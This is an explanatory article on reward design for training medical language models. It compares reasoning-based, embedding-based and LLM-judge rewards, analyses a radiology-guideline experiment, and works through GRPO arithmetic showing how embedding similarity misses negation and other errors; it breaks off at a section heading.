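# Do Reasoning-Based Rewards Catch the Logical Errors and Clinical Nuance That Embedding and LLM-Judge Rewards Miss?

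## What are reasoning-based, embedding-based and LLM-judge rewards?

In language model training, a reward is a number that a program assigns to a model's output. Reinforcement learning makes outputs with high rewards more likely and outputs with low rewards less likely. Developers now use it to train medical language models for tasks such as answering exam questions or advising on which scan to order. These models usually write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a reasoning-based reward depends on the trace. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (Tziakouri and Menolascina, 2025) reports that most medical models trained with reinforcement learning still receive rewards for a correct answer in the correct format.

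### How a reward changes a model

The model being trained is called the policy. It receives a question and samples a trace and an answer. A reward function turns that output into a number, which an optimiser uses to adjust the policy's weights. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reward source, which defines what counts as good, from the optimiser, which determines how far the policy moves in response.

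One optimiser, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns up in much of the medical work. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. It samples several outputs for the same question and takes their average reward as the expectation. Each output then gets an advantage:

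advantage = (reward of this output − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of an output's tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) when the output's advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the changes small. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

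A real case supplies the question. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, re-examined a benchmark of medical calculations. One of its patients is a 57-year-old man with a measured blood sodium of 127 mmol/L and a glucose of 527 mg/dL. Very high glucose lowers the sodium reading, so doctors correct for it. The question asks for the corrected value by an equation that Hillier published in 1999:

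127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.25

A language model wrote 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.43 instead. It used the wrong coefficient and didn't subtract 100. The first mistake lowers the result and the second raises it, so they partly cancel. The benchmark accepts any figure within 5% of the right one, here 130.39 to 144.11, so it marked the answer correct.

In the table below, output A is the correct solution and output B is the solution with the wrong equation. C and D are made-up examples added to fill out the group. The "strict" reward is 1 only if the answer falls in the accepted range and the equation is right.

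| Output | Result | Outcome reward | Advantage | Strict reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct equation | 137.25 | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B: wrong coefficient, no subtraction | 135.43 | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C: no correction at all | 127.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D: correction with the wrong sign | 116.75 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the outcome reward, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B each get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1. Training therefore reinforces B's wrong equation as strongly as A's right one. Changing the optimiser would not help, because the calculation doesn't use the equation. Under the strict reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, and B's advantage becomes negative.

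Under this formula, doubling all four rewards or adding ten to each does not change the advantages. A scoring method can therefore be far too generous overall and do little harm, as long as it still ranks better outputs above worse ones. If it gives all four outputs the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group.

### Outcome reward and process reward

An outcome reward can be a few lines of code. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations, with a reward of −1 if the output breaks the required format, 1 if the option letter matches the answer key, and 0 otherwise. Such a reward takes little compute, is hard to dispute, and needs no examples of good reasoning.

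Checking only the final answer can miss bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues separately graded the choice of formula, the values taken from the patient's notes, the arithmetic and the final answer on 940 cases, and counted a case as correct only if all four passed. Under this scheme, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, though some of that fall may come from a tighter numerical tolerance rather than hidden reasoning errors. The same pattern appears in mathematics. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, cites a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level problems.

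Outcome rewards have a second weakness, even when the final answer is a good guide, because they are given only once, at the end. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, define the outcome reward as zero at every token except the last, and attribute the problem of credit assignment (working out which part of a long output earned the reward) to this sparsity. In GRPO's outcome version, every token of an output gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one.

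A process reward scores the steps instead. *DeepSeekMath* describes a GRPO variant that uses one. A separate model scores each step, and the optimiser normalises those scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. In output B, a low score for the equation would count against the tokens that state it, but not against the correct multiplication that follows.

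### Four ways to score a trace

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network computes from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two such lists as arrows in space and divides their dot product by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 for arrows pointing the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. An embedding-based reward uses cosine similarity to compare the policy's trace with a reference text, usually an expert's reasoning. One version finds the closest match in the trace for each sentence of the reference, then averages the similarity scores. This reward is quick to compute, but it measures resemblance to the reference and doesn't separately check whether the trace is true.

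An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Its instructions may include the correct answer, an expert's reasoning or a rubric (a list of explicit criteria). Lee and Hockenmaier describe three common tasks for it: deciding whether a whole reasoning trace is correct, finding the first wrong step, and judging one step given those before it. A reasoning judge writes out its own reasoning before giving the grade. Pan and colleagues contrast judges that write critiques with older reward models, which use an extra output layer to produce a single number. A written critique is easier to inspect than a number, but it is still a model's opinion, and Yang and colleagues point out that judge scores remain proxies for the real objective.

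A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a trace. Developers train some PRMs on labels for whether each step is correct, and others on estimates of how likely the step is to lead to the right answer. A related kind of verifier looks up information. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the verification task as deciding whether a multi-step answer to a medical question contains any error. Its verifier alternates between analysing the trace, writing search queries and reading the retrieved medical documents until it reaches a verdict.

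A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of entity, relation and entity, such as (nitrofurantoin, treats, urinary tract infection). Triples that share an entity join into paths, and a path can serve as the skeleton of an exam question. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, generated questions from paths in a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, a standard vocabulary of medicine. Each question therefore came with a path that leads to its answer. Part of their reward is path coverage:

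coverage = number of path tokens that appear in the trace ÷ number of path tokens

The path tokens are the words for the entities along the path. A trace that mentions three of four tokens scores 0.75. The graph supplies the reference, so no one has to annotate steps.

### Two choices, not three rival kinds

The two reasoning-based rewards that Tziakouri and Menolascina used to train models on guidelines for medical imaging were an embedding-based reward and an LLM judge. In their paper's limitations section, they credit reasoning-based rewards with better performance, then warn that "embedding- and LLM-based methods may overlook logical errors and clinical nuances". Reasoning-based rewards are commonly treated as a third option, separate from the other two, because of this wording, but both statements are about the same two rewards.

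"Reasoning-based" describes what receives the score. "Embedding-based" and "LLM judge" describe how the score comes about. Lee and Hockenmaier ask for a similar separation across the whole field, between the criterion (what to evaluate) and the metric (how to evaluate it), and they blame loose terminology for much of the field's fragmentation. The two choices combine freely:

| Method | Final answer | Whole trace | Single step |
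|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Match with the answer key | Presence of the required format | Recalculation of each sum |
| Text similarity | Closeness to a reference answer | Closeness to an expert's reasoning | Closeness to the nearest expert step |
| LLM judge | Grade for the answer | Grade for the trace | Verdict on each step |
| Trained verifier | Probability that the answer is right | Verdict on whether any error is present | PRM score |
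| Knowledge graph | Match with the end of the path | Path coverage | Look-up of each claim as a triple |

Rewards in the "Final answer" column are outcome rewards. All the others are reasoning-based, but they have little else in common. Even the reward in the top row counts as reasoning-based. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical formula for medical GRPO training as a weighted sum of accuracy, "logic" and grounding. The logic term is supposed to assess the causal coherence of the steps, but the paper's method for this is a rule-based format check, such as whether the reasoning sits between the right tags, which a nonsensical trace can pass with full marks.

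The question about rewards and errors has two parts. The first is whether scoring the trace helps, compared with scoring only the answer, which can be tested with training runs that differ only in whether the reward includes the trace. The second is which scoring method detects the errors that matter. Testing that requires traces with known errors and a count of how many each method flags. A good result on one test does not settle the other question, because a policy could improve under a trace reward that misses most errors, perhaps because imitating experts' prose also teaches it some of their facts.

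### Errors and the properties of a trace

A logical error is a step that contradicts, or does not follow from, the facts and steps before it. For example, a trace might record a patient's age as 80 and then apply the points for people under 75. Clinical nuance means patient-specific detail that changes the right decision. For example, one question Zhang and colleagues trained on describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has a urinary infection. The correct answer is nitrofurantoin, and the other options include ciprofloxacin and doxycycline, which doctors generally avoid in pregnancy. A trace that doesn't account for the pregnancy may be consistent throughout and still recommend the wrong drug.

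Wang and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a library of formulas and let it run code for the arithmetic. Formula errors fell by 77.5% and arithmetic errors by 82.6%, but misreadings of clinical meaning, such as treating "trace ascites" (a little fluid in the abdomen) as no ascites, fell by only 26.9%. These tools helped much more where an explicit rule existed than where the model had to interpret the notes.

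Three properties of a trace are easy to confuse, partly because the literature uses "faithfulness" for more than one of them:

- Soundness: the steps are true and follow from one another.
- Groundedness: the patient record or the cited evidence supports the claims.
- Faithfulness: the trace reflects what actually produced the model's answer.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls the first property validity and points out that a trace may report exactly what the model relied on and still be wrong. The sodium answer may be an example. Its trace is grounded in the patient's record, since both values are right, but it is unsound, since the equation is wrong. It may well be faithful, because 135.43 is exactly what the wrong equation gives. The opposite failure is harder to spot. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness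 from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

No score computed from the text alone can establish faithfulness. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) would mark down a correct answer with invalid reasoning, but it also cautions that its marks do not show whether the written reasoning caused the answer. Testing that requires changing the evidence or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) deleted from exam questions the clinical concepts that six models had cited as their reasons. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. That figure may understate how much the models used them, since a vignette often contains several clues to the same diagnosis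 and the answer can stay the same when one is removed.

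## What did the experiment behind the question find?

The warning about overlooked logical errors and clinical nuance comes at the end of a paper on medical imaging. In October 2025, Tziakouri and Menolascina, of the University of Edinburgh, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether a scan is appropriate for a given condition, and tested two rewards for its reasoning. Both rewards improved the model's answers. They did not measure how many errors either reward missed.

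### The task and the data

The American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes Appropriateness Criteria to help doctors choose imaging tests and treatments. Expert panels write these guidelines and review them every year. As of September 2025, the guidelines covered 257 imaging topics. Each topic includes variants, which are specific clinical situations. For each variant, the panel rates each procedure as "Usually Appropriate", "May Be Appropriate" or "Usually Not Appropriate", and explains why.

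Tziakouri and Menolascina extracted about 1,800 entries covering 30 conditions, from breast pain to head trauma in children. Each entry pairs a condition, variant and procedure with the panel's rating. About 64% of the ratings are "Usually Not Appropriate". They used 70% of the entries for training and the rest, roughly 540, for testing.

The panels' explanations are long, so a second language model, with human oversight, condensed each one into a short list of claims that served as the reference reasoning. The paper describes ACR reasoning as usually "unordered factual points rather than complex logical chains". The guidelines are therefore not well suited to studying logical errors, because a list of separate facts contains few inferences that could be wrong.

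### Four variants and two reasoning rewards

All four variants started from Llama 3.1 8B. Training used GRPO with six sampled outputs per question and made about two passes through the data. The variants differed in whether the model could read evidence and in what earned a reward:

| Variant | Evidence in the prompt | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Correct rating, correct format |
| Citations | Condensed abstracts of studies the guideline cites | Correct rating, correct format |
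| LLM Eval | Same as Citations | Correct rating, correct format, judge's score for the reasoning |
| MedReason-Embed | Same as Citations | Correct format, joint reward for rating and reasoning |

The judge in LLM Eval was Qwen1.5-1.8B, a model less than a quarter the size of the policy. It scored the trace from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the reference reasoning for concept overlap, logical consistency and use of evidence. The paper gives no figures on how well a model this small could recognise a logical error. Later projects have used much larger judges. *MedUPS* (2026), on uncommon medical cases, used DeepSeek-Chat to grade answers on four criteria, including whether the visible patient information supports the answer.

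MedReason-Embed used text similarity instead:

joint reward = (1 if the rating is correct, otherwise 0) × (average, over the reference sentences, of each one's highest cosine similarity with any sentence in the trace)

If the reference has three sentences and their best matches in the trace score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.7. An output with the right rating earns 0.7, and one with the wrong rating earns nothing, however good its reasoning. Tziakouri and Menolascina chose multiplication to tie good reasoning to the right decision. In LLM Eval, the judge's score is a separate term, so a trace can earn credit even when the rating is wrong.

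This difference matters once GRPO compares the outputs in a group. If four outputs all had the right rating and format, with average similarities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, the Citations rewards would score them equally and the model would learn nothing from them. Under the joint reward, the standard GRPO formula gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A small difference in resemblance to the expert's text then has a large effect on training, and a correct answer is penalized for being explained differently. If all four ratings are wrong, the joint reward is 0 for every output and can't rank them. The judge's separate score still can, but it may reinforce a wrong rating that comes with a well-written trace.

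### Results on the original 30 conditions

The main measure was macro F1. For each rating, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives that rating) with recall (what share of the true cases it finds). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the three ratings' F1 scores, so the rarer ratings count as much as "Usually Not Appropriate". Weighted F1 counts each rating in proportion to its frequency.

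| Model | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Alignment score (out of 10) | Entity-overlap F1 | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.5% | 37.1% | 5.64 | 37.9% | 1.0 |
| Citations | 45.6% | 56.6% | 7.28 | 61.2% | 1.2 |
| LLM Eval | 52.7% | 65.6% | 7.57 | 65.4% | 1.8 |
| MedReason-Embed | 51.6% | 65.6% | 7.67 | 65.5% | 1.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.7% | 56.2% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no extra training | 47.0% | 53.7% | – | – | – |

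The paper's abstract reports an 18% improvement in macro F1 for MedReason-Embed, which is its lead of 18.1 percentage points over the Baseline, a model that had no evidence to read. Citations had evidence but the same rewards as the Baseline, and it scored 12.1 points higher than the Baseline. About two-thirds of the reported improvement therefore came with the evidence, before any reward for reasoning was added. MedReason-Embed scored 6.0 points higher than Citations, and LLM Eval scored 7.1 points higher than Citations.

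The Baseline is also a weak point of comparison. Its weighted F1 was lower than the roughly 50% that a program would get by answering "Usually Not Appropriate" every time. That program would have a precision of about 0.64 and a recall of 1 on that rating, for an F1 of 2 × 0.64 ÷ 1.64 = 0.78, and an F1 of zero on the other two ratings. Its macro F1 would be about 26%.

Evidence may help less elsewhere. *GuideSkill* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave four language models retrieved guideline text for diagnosing patients, and average accuracy fell slightly for three of them. Those models had to work from undiagnosed cases, whereas the Edinburgh model had a much easier starting point because it received studies that the ACR's own panel had cited for the condition in question.

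The two reasoning rewards finished 1.1 points apart. Tziakouri and Menolascina compared the models with McNemar's test, which looks at the cases where exactly one of two models is right, and found significant differences between every pair except this one. That doesn't show that the two rewards are equally good, because the test set is small and McNemar's test doesn't measure how much the scores might change if the training were repeated. The paper reports a single score for each variant.

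LLM Eval and MedReason-Embed differ more clearly in running time. The Baseline took about two hours on one A100 GPU, so the relative times imply roughly 3.6 hours for LLM Eval and 2.6 for MedReason-Embed. An extra hour matters little in a run this small, but the difference would matter more in a long run or with a larger judge.

The last two rows of the table are less informative about rewards because both models gave only a rating, with no reasoning, and one had no training on the task. The other, a supervised model trained directly on the correct ratings, mostly predicted "Usually Not Appropriate".

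### Results on unseen conditions

The ordinary test entries came from the same 30 conditions as the training entries, so the model had trained on closely related cases. For a harder test, Tziakouri and Menolascina used four other conditions: ovarian cancer screening, seizures and epilepsy, chronic elbow pain, and thoracic back pain. They ran this test once with the studies the ACR cites and once with studies their system retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical literature.

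| Model | Macro F1, ACR's studies | Weighted F1, ACR's studies | Macro F1, retrieved studies | Weighted F1, retrieved studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (reads no studies) | 31.0% | 34.5% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Citations | 40.5% | 53.0% | 40.4% | 46.6% |
| LLM Eval | 46.6% | 63.6% | 43.8% | 54.9% |
| MedReason-Embed | 44.5% | 63.3% | 45.9% | 55.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.3% | 65.1% | – | – |
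| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.7% | 60.0% | – | – |

Both reasoning rewards still outscored Citations, by 3.4 to 6.1 points in macro F1. Which of the two scored higher depended on the source of the evidence, which is consistent with there being little difference between them. With retrieved studies, their weighted F1 fell by more than 8 points.

The comparisons with other kinds of model hold up less well on the four unseen conditions. The paper concludes that its two reasoning-trained models beat supervised fine-tuning there. They did on macro F1, but the supervised model had the highest weighted F1 of all the models. The 405B model, which the smaller models had beaten on the original conditions, had the highest macro F1. Four conditions are too few to settle these rankings, and the authors call for a larger set.

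### What the comparisons can establish

The cleanest comparison is between Citations and LLM Eval, which had the same evidence and the same rewards except for the judge's score. This comparison is decent evidence that scoring the trace helped the model choose the right rating on this task.

The comparison between LLM Eval and MedReason-Embed is harder to interpret because they differ in both their scoring method and how they combine rewards. LLM Eval added a judge's score to the answer reward, while MedReason-Embed multiplied similarity by correctness. A weaker scoring method could therefore have matched a stronger one if it was paired with a better way of combining rewards. Comparing the scoring methods alone would require two more runs, one that multiplies the judge's score by correctness and one that adds similarity as a separate term.

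It is also unclear why the reasoning rewards helped. Each reference summarises the panel's grounds for a particular rating. A model rewarded for resembling it may learn the ACR's facts about a procedure without getting better at drawing conclusions from them. A useful control would shuffle the references between conditions, so that the reward still varied but was based on the wrong content. This control matters because Pan and colleagues describe experiments in mathematics where even random rewards raised scores. Those gains were large for one Qwen model and weaker for Llama 3, so the risk that scores rose regardless of the references' content is probably smaller here, but the run would have needed few resources.

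MedReason-Embed's total reward jumped after the first pass through the training data and later levelled off at about 1.4 out of 2. Tziakouri and Menolascina suggest that the jump may mark an "aha moment", after which the model seems to weigh radiation risk against diagnostic sensitivity much as an expert would. The curve can't show this, because a trace that merely mentions radiation risk and sensitivity will also tend to resemble an expert's text more closely and earn a higher reward.

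### Why the experiment could not count errors

The paper measured reasoning quality in two ways. For the alignment score, a language model rated the trace for clinical relevance and medical knowledge. For the entity-overlap score, a program extracted medical terms and set phrases from the trace and from the expert's reasoning, then calculated how well the two lists matched.

Neither measure counts false claims or steps that don't follow. For example, the made-up sentences "CT exposes the child to radiation, so ultrasound is preferable" and "Ultrasound exposes the child to radiation, so CT is preferable" contain the same medical terms, but the second is wrong. An LLM rater might well notice the error, but a reader couldn't tell whether it had from a single score for relevance and knowledge.

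Both measures also resemble the rewards used in training, so training should improve scores on them somewhat. Even so, the improvement from the reasoning rewards was small. Giving the model access to evidence raised the alignment score by 1.64 points, and the reasoning rewards raised it by another 0.29 with the judge or 0.39 with similarity.

The F1 scores depend only on the rating, so they don't measure the quality of the reasoning. The averages also don't show where the models went wrong. Clinical nuance probably matters most for "May Be Appropriate", the least clear-cut rating, but the paper gives no separate results for it.

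The authors caution that their rewards may miss logical errors and clinical nuance, but they did not test this. The caveat is reasonable. The joint reward uses only the best match for each reference sentence, so an additional false sentence does not lower the reward, and a 1.8-billion-parameter judge is a weak check on medical logic by current standards. To test the caveat, radiologists would have to mark the errors in a sample of traces and compare their marks with the rewards those traces received. The authors instead propose knowledge graphs, stronger medical models and collaboration with clinical experts as future work.

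### Later work

The experiment appears not to have been replicated or revised by early December 2026. Pan and colleagues describe its reward in their survey without testing it, and Cao and colleagues cite it only as an example of using guidelines as a training signal.

Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, are more critical. They group it with medical rewards that depend on fixed references and leave out what a real care team went on to do. In their system, a language model with access to the rest of a patient's hospital record writes a rubric for that patient, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. The reward is the sum of the points for the criteria that apply to an output, divided by the sum of all the positive points and limited to between 0 and 1. For example, if the criteria were worth +10, +5 and −8, an output that met the first, missed the second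 and committed the unsafe act described in the third would score (10 − 8) ÷ 15 = 0.13. This reward can therefore cancel most of the credit for good content when an output makes a specific mistake, which the Edinburgh similarity formula cannot do.

Text similarity has a much smaller role in *RSIMed* (2026), a system for training medical models. Its reward has seven weighted terms. Similarity has a weight of 0.05 and applies only to the final answer, while a judge's grade for the reasoning has a weight of 0.15. RSIMed adds the terms together, as LLM Eval does, so reasoning can earn credit even when the diagnosis is wrong.

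## Which errors does an embedding-based reward miss?

An embedding-based reward can miss an error in two ways. The embedding model may give a false sentence almost the same vector as the true one, so the similarity barely falls. Or the formula that combines the similarities may leave out the false sentence. A better embedding model can help only with the first problem.

### Why opposite statements get similar embeddings

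Most embedding models are trained to reduce the distance between similar texts and increase it between dissimilar ones, as Opitz and Michail (2026) describe in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a Tibetan–Chinese model this way, using translations as the similar pairs and the other sentences in each training batch as the dissimilar ones. Most of those other sentences are about something else, so the model can tell them apart by topic and vocabulary alone. "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" will seldom appear as a dissimilar pair, so training puts little weight on the word "no".

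The scales people use to rate similarity have the same bias. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points out that the standard scale depends mainly on topic. Its lowest score means that two texts are about different things, and it has no obvious score for a sentence paired with its negation. Antonyms cause similar trouble. Doctors write "increased" and "decreased" next to the same words, and models that learn from context give such words similar vectors.

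### Negation

Embedding models were already missing contradictions in 2019, when *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* was first published. Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained sentence models on 1.7 million biomedical articles. Their best single model's similarity scores correlated well with expert ratings on 100 sentence pairs (0.819). However, the same model gave an average similarity of 0.652 to 11 pairs that experts had rated as highly similar, compared with 0.930 to 13 pairs that contradicted each other through negation and 0.968 to seven that did so through antonyms. All six models tested scored the contradictions higher than the true paraphrases. The sets were too small for a significance test, and these models are now obsolete.

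Cao tested ten newer, general-purpose models on a much larger set of sentence pairs. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the models rated the original as more similar to its negation or to the second sentence. When people had rated the pair's similarity at 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, or roughly equivalent, the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases. For near-perfect paraphrases, rated above 0.8, the paraphrase was closer in 77.25% of cases and the negation in the rest.

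A clinical example comes from Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*. They needed to score short free-text answers taken from pathology and radiology reports, and compared three embedding models on sample pairs:

| Pair | MiniLM (small, general) | MPNet (larger, general) | EmbeddingGemma (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|
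| "No evidence of tumour" / "Evidence of tumour" | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| "History of diabetes" / "No history of diabetes" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| "Heart attack" / "Myocardial infarction" | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| "Liver metastases" / "Metastatic lesion in liver" | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Spaanderman and colleagues chose the medical model because it was best at matching synonyms and abbreviations. But it also gave the highest scores to the two pairs of opposites, well above its score for two descriptions of the same liver disease. These are single examples rather than a benchmark, but they suggest that medical vocabulary training doesn't fix negation and may make it worse. Spaanderman and colleagues advise using fixed categories and rules instead of similarity for negated, uncertain and conditional statements.

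Some of the lost information is recoverable. Cao measured how much each number in an embedding helped separate paraphrases from negations, then gave the helpful ones more weight. This improved the handling of negation without retraining the models. Cao still recommends the ordinary weights for other tasks, which depend more on topic.

### Numbers, sides and time

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, give a medical example as motivation. "Blood pressure is 120/80 mmHg" and "blood pressure is 180/110 mmHg" share most of their wording but imply very different risks. However, they tested embedding models on financial text. Each item had a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, and two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. A model passed if it placed the question closer to the right answer than to the wrong one. Thirteen models averaged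 54%, when guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models scored 56%, compared with 51% for older designs.

Opitz and Michail removed the surrounding sentence and tested bare quantities of length, mass, volume and time. They checked, for example, whether a model placed "2 meters" closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". Average accuracy across 24 models was 68%, and the best model reached 75%. Similarity tended to follow how the digits looked. Two widely used models placed 2.5 closer to 7.5 than to 3, whatever the unit. Newer and larger models had no clear advantage. Reweighting the embeddings, which had worked for negation, raised the average rank correlation by only three points out of 100, so the embeddings may largely lack information about size.

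Neither study tested drug doses, but their results give little reason to expect an embedding to reflect a misplaced decimal point, which can cause a tenfold dosing error.

*QureRadEmbed* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that embedding models can confuse left and right. It tested a general embedding model on radiology text, again by having it choose the better match from two candidates. The model chose correctly 66.1% of the time when the candidates differed in side and 52.1% when they differed in size. The team, at the medical imaging company Qure.ai, then trained the model on about 1.3 million radiology reports and on artificial examples that changed one attribute at a time. Average accuracy across ten attributes, including side, size, certainty and change over time, rose to 99.6%.

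That shows an embedding model can learn these distinctions, but the test sentences came from the same generator as the training examples, so the test doesn't measure how the model would do on freely written reasoning. Someone also has to decide how much each mismatch should count. One of the scoring rules behind the training gives size a weight of 2.5, side 1.0 and certainty 0.6, but a surgeon about to operate would probably choose different weights.

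There is less evidence on time order. Deng and colleagues left dates out of their test because comparing them is more complex. Prabhu and colleagues' test includes change over time among its ten attributes, but this covers whether a finding has grown or shrunk, not whether a rash came before or after an antibiotic. They also trained their model to give a perfect similarity score to a report with its findings reordered, which is sensible for a list of findings but not for a chain of reasoning.

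### The arithmetic of the best-match reward

The reward that Tziakouri and Menolascina used for imaging decisions averages the reference sentences' best matches in the trace. Suppose an adult has had low back pain for a week and the question is whether to order an MRI scan. The right rating is "Usually Not Appropriate", and the reference reasoning has three sentences:

1. The patient has no warning signs of serious disease.
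2. The pain usually improves within weeks.
3. An early MRI rarely changes the treatment.

The similarities below are illustrative, not measured on these sentences. The 0.96 in the last row is the medical model's score for the two tumour phrases.

| Trace | Best match for 1 | Best match for 2 | Best match for 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: faithful paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.840 |
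| B: A with sentence 1 negated | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.830 |
| C: A plus two false sentences | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.840 |
| D: A in reverse order | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.840 |
| E: A without sentence 3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.723 |
| F: copy of the reference with sentence 1 negated | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.987 |

According to Trace B, the patient does have warning signs, which would normally be a reason for a doctor to order the scan. This error lowers the trace's score by 0.01. The embedding captures little of the change, and averaging then divides that small difference by the number of reference sentences. With ten reference sentences instead of three, the same error would lower the score by 0.003.

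The result for trace C doesn't depend on the made-up values. For each reference sentence, the formula takes the maximum similarity to any sentence in the trace, and then it averages these maxima. Adding a sentence to the trace can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score doesn't penalize false additions or contradictions. If a trace includes both "there are no warning signs" and "there are warning signs", only the better match counts. Pham and Ngo (2025) report a real answer of this kind from *RARL*, their system for answering questions about medical images. The correct diagnosis was pneumonia, and the model answered with pneumonia, lung cancer and other lung diseases. A best-match score would give credit for pneumonia and ignore the rest.

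Sentence order also has no effect on the reward, because the embedding model processes each sentence separately and neither the maximum nor the average uses a sentence's position. A trace can state its conclusion before its evidence, or place "therefore" between two unrelated facts, and keep nearly all its reward. This matters little for the imaging guidelines, whose reasoning is mostly a list of separate points, but it would matter a great deal for a calculation or a diagnosis by elimination.

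Trace E, which leaves out a point, has the largest loss in the table. The formula is a reasonable check of whether a trace covers what the expert covered, but a poor check of whether the trace is true. Trace F, a near-copy with a reversed fact, scores 0.147 higher than a faithful paraphrase.

Spaanderman and colleagues partly fix this for lists, such as a patient's symptoms, by averaging the similarity in both directions, so that each item in the output also needs a match in the reference. If the two false sentences in trace C had best matches of 0.55 and 0.50, the reverse average would be (0.88 + 0.84 + 0.80 + 0.55 + 0.50) ÷ 5 = 0.714, and averaging the two directions would lower the score from 0.840 to 0.777. But a true sentence that the expert didn't write would lower the score just as much, and the negated sentence in trace B would still pass because it has a close match in both directions.

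### How GRPO magnifies differences in wording

A gap of 0.01 looks harmless, but because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, only the relative gaps count. Suppose the policy samples traces A, B, C and F for the same question, all with the right rating:

| Trace | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: faithful paraphrase | 0.840 | −0.53 |
| B: A with sentence 1 negated | 0.830 | −0.68 |
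| C: A plus two false sentences | 0.840 | −0.53 |
| F: copy with sentence 1 negated | 0.987 | +1.73 |

Training would make the only fully correct trace less likely and the near-copy with the reversed fact more likely.

Even tiny differences in phrasing can dominate the training signal. Four sound traces with rewards of 0.842, 0.841, 0.840 and 0.839 get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The highest and lowest of these are larger in size than the +1 and −1 produced by an outcome reward that marks two answers right and two wrong. Over many questions, the effects of random differences in phrasing should partly cancel out, but a consistent preference for the reference's wording would not.

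Two other medical projects, Pham and Ngo's and *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Rui, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also divide by the standard deviation and use BERTScore, an embedding-based measure, to reward open-ended answers. Rui and colleagues noticed that all-or-nothing and continuous rewards produce advantages with different variance, which changes the size of the updates. They tried reweighting the questions by type, but got better results by training on multiple-choice and yes/no questions first and open-ended ones afterwards.

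Zhang and colleagues dealt with noise in their Tibetan work by setting the reward to zero below a similarity threshold and rescaling the scores above it to run from 0 to 1. This stops training from rewarding small differences among bad outputs. It has no effect when every output in a group scores above the threshold, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the rescaling.

It is unclear how much this affected the imaging experiment, because Tziakouri and Menolascina describe their advantages as relative to the group mean and do not mention the standard deviation. If they did not divide by it, small gaps would have stayed small, but the ranking of the traces would have been the same.

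### Similarity scores and radiologists' error counts

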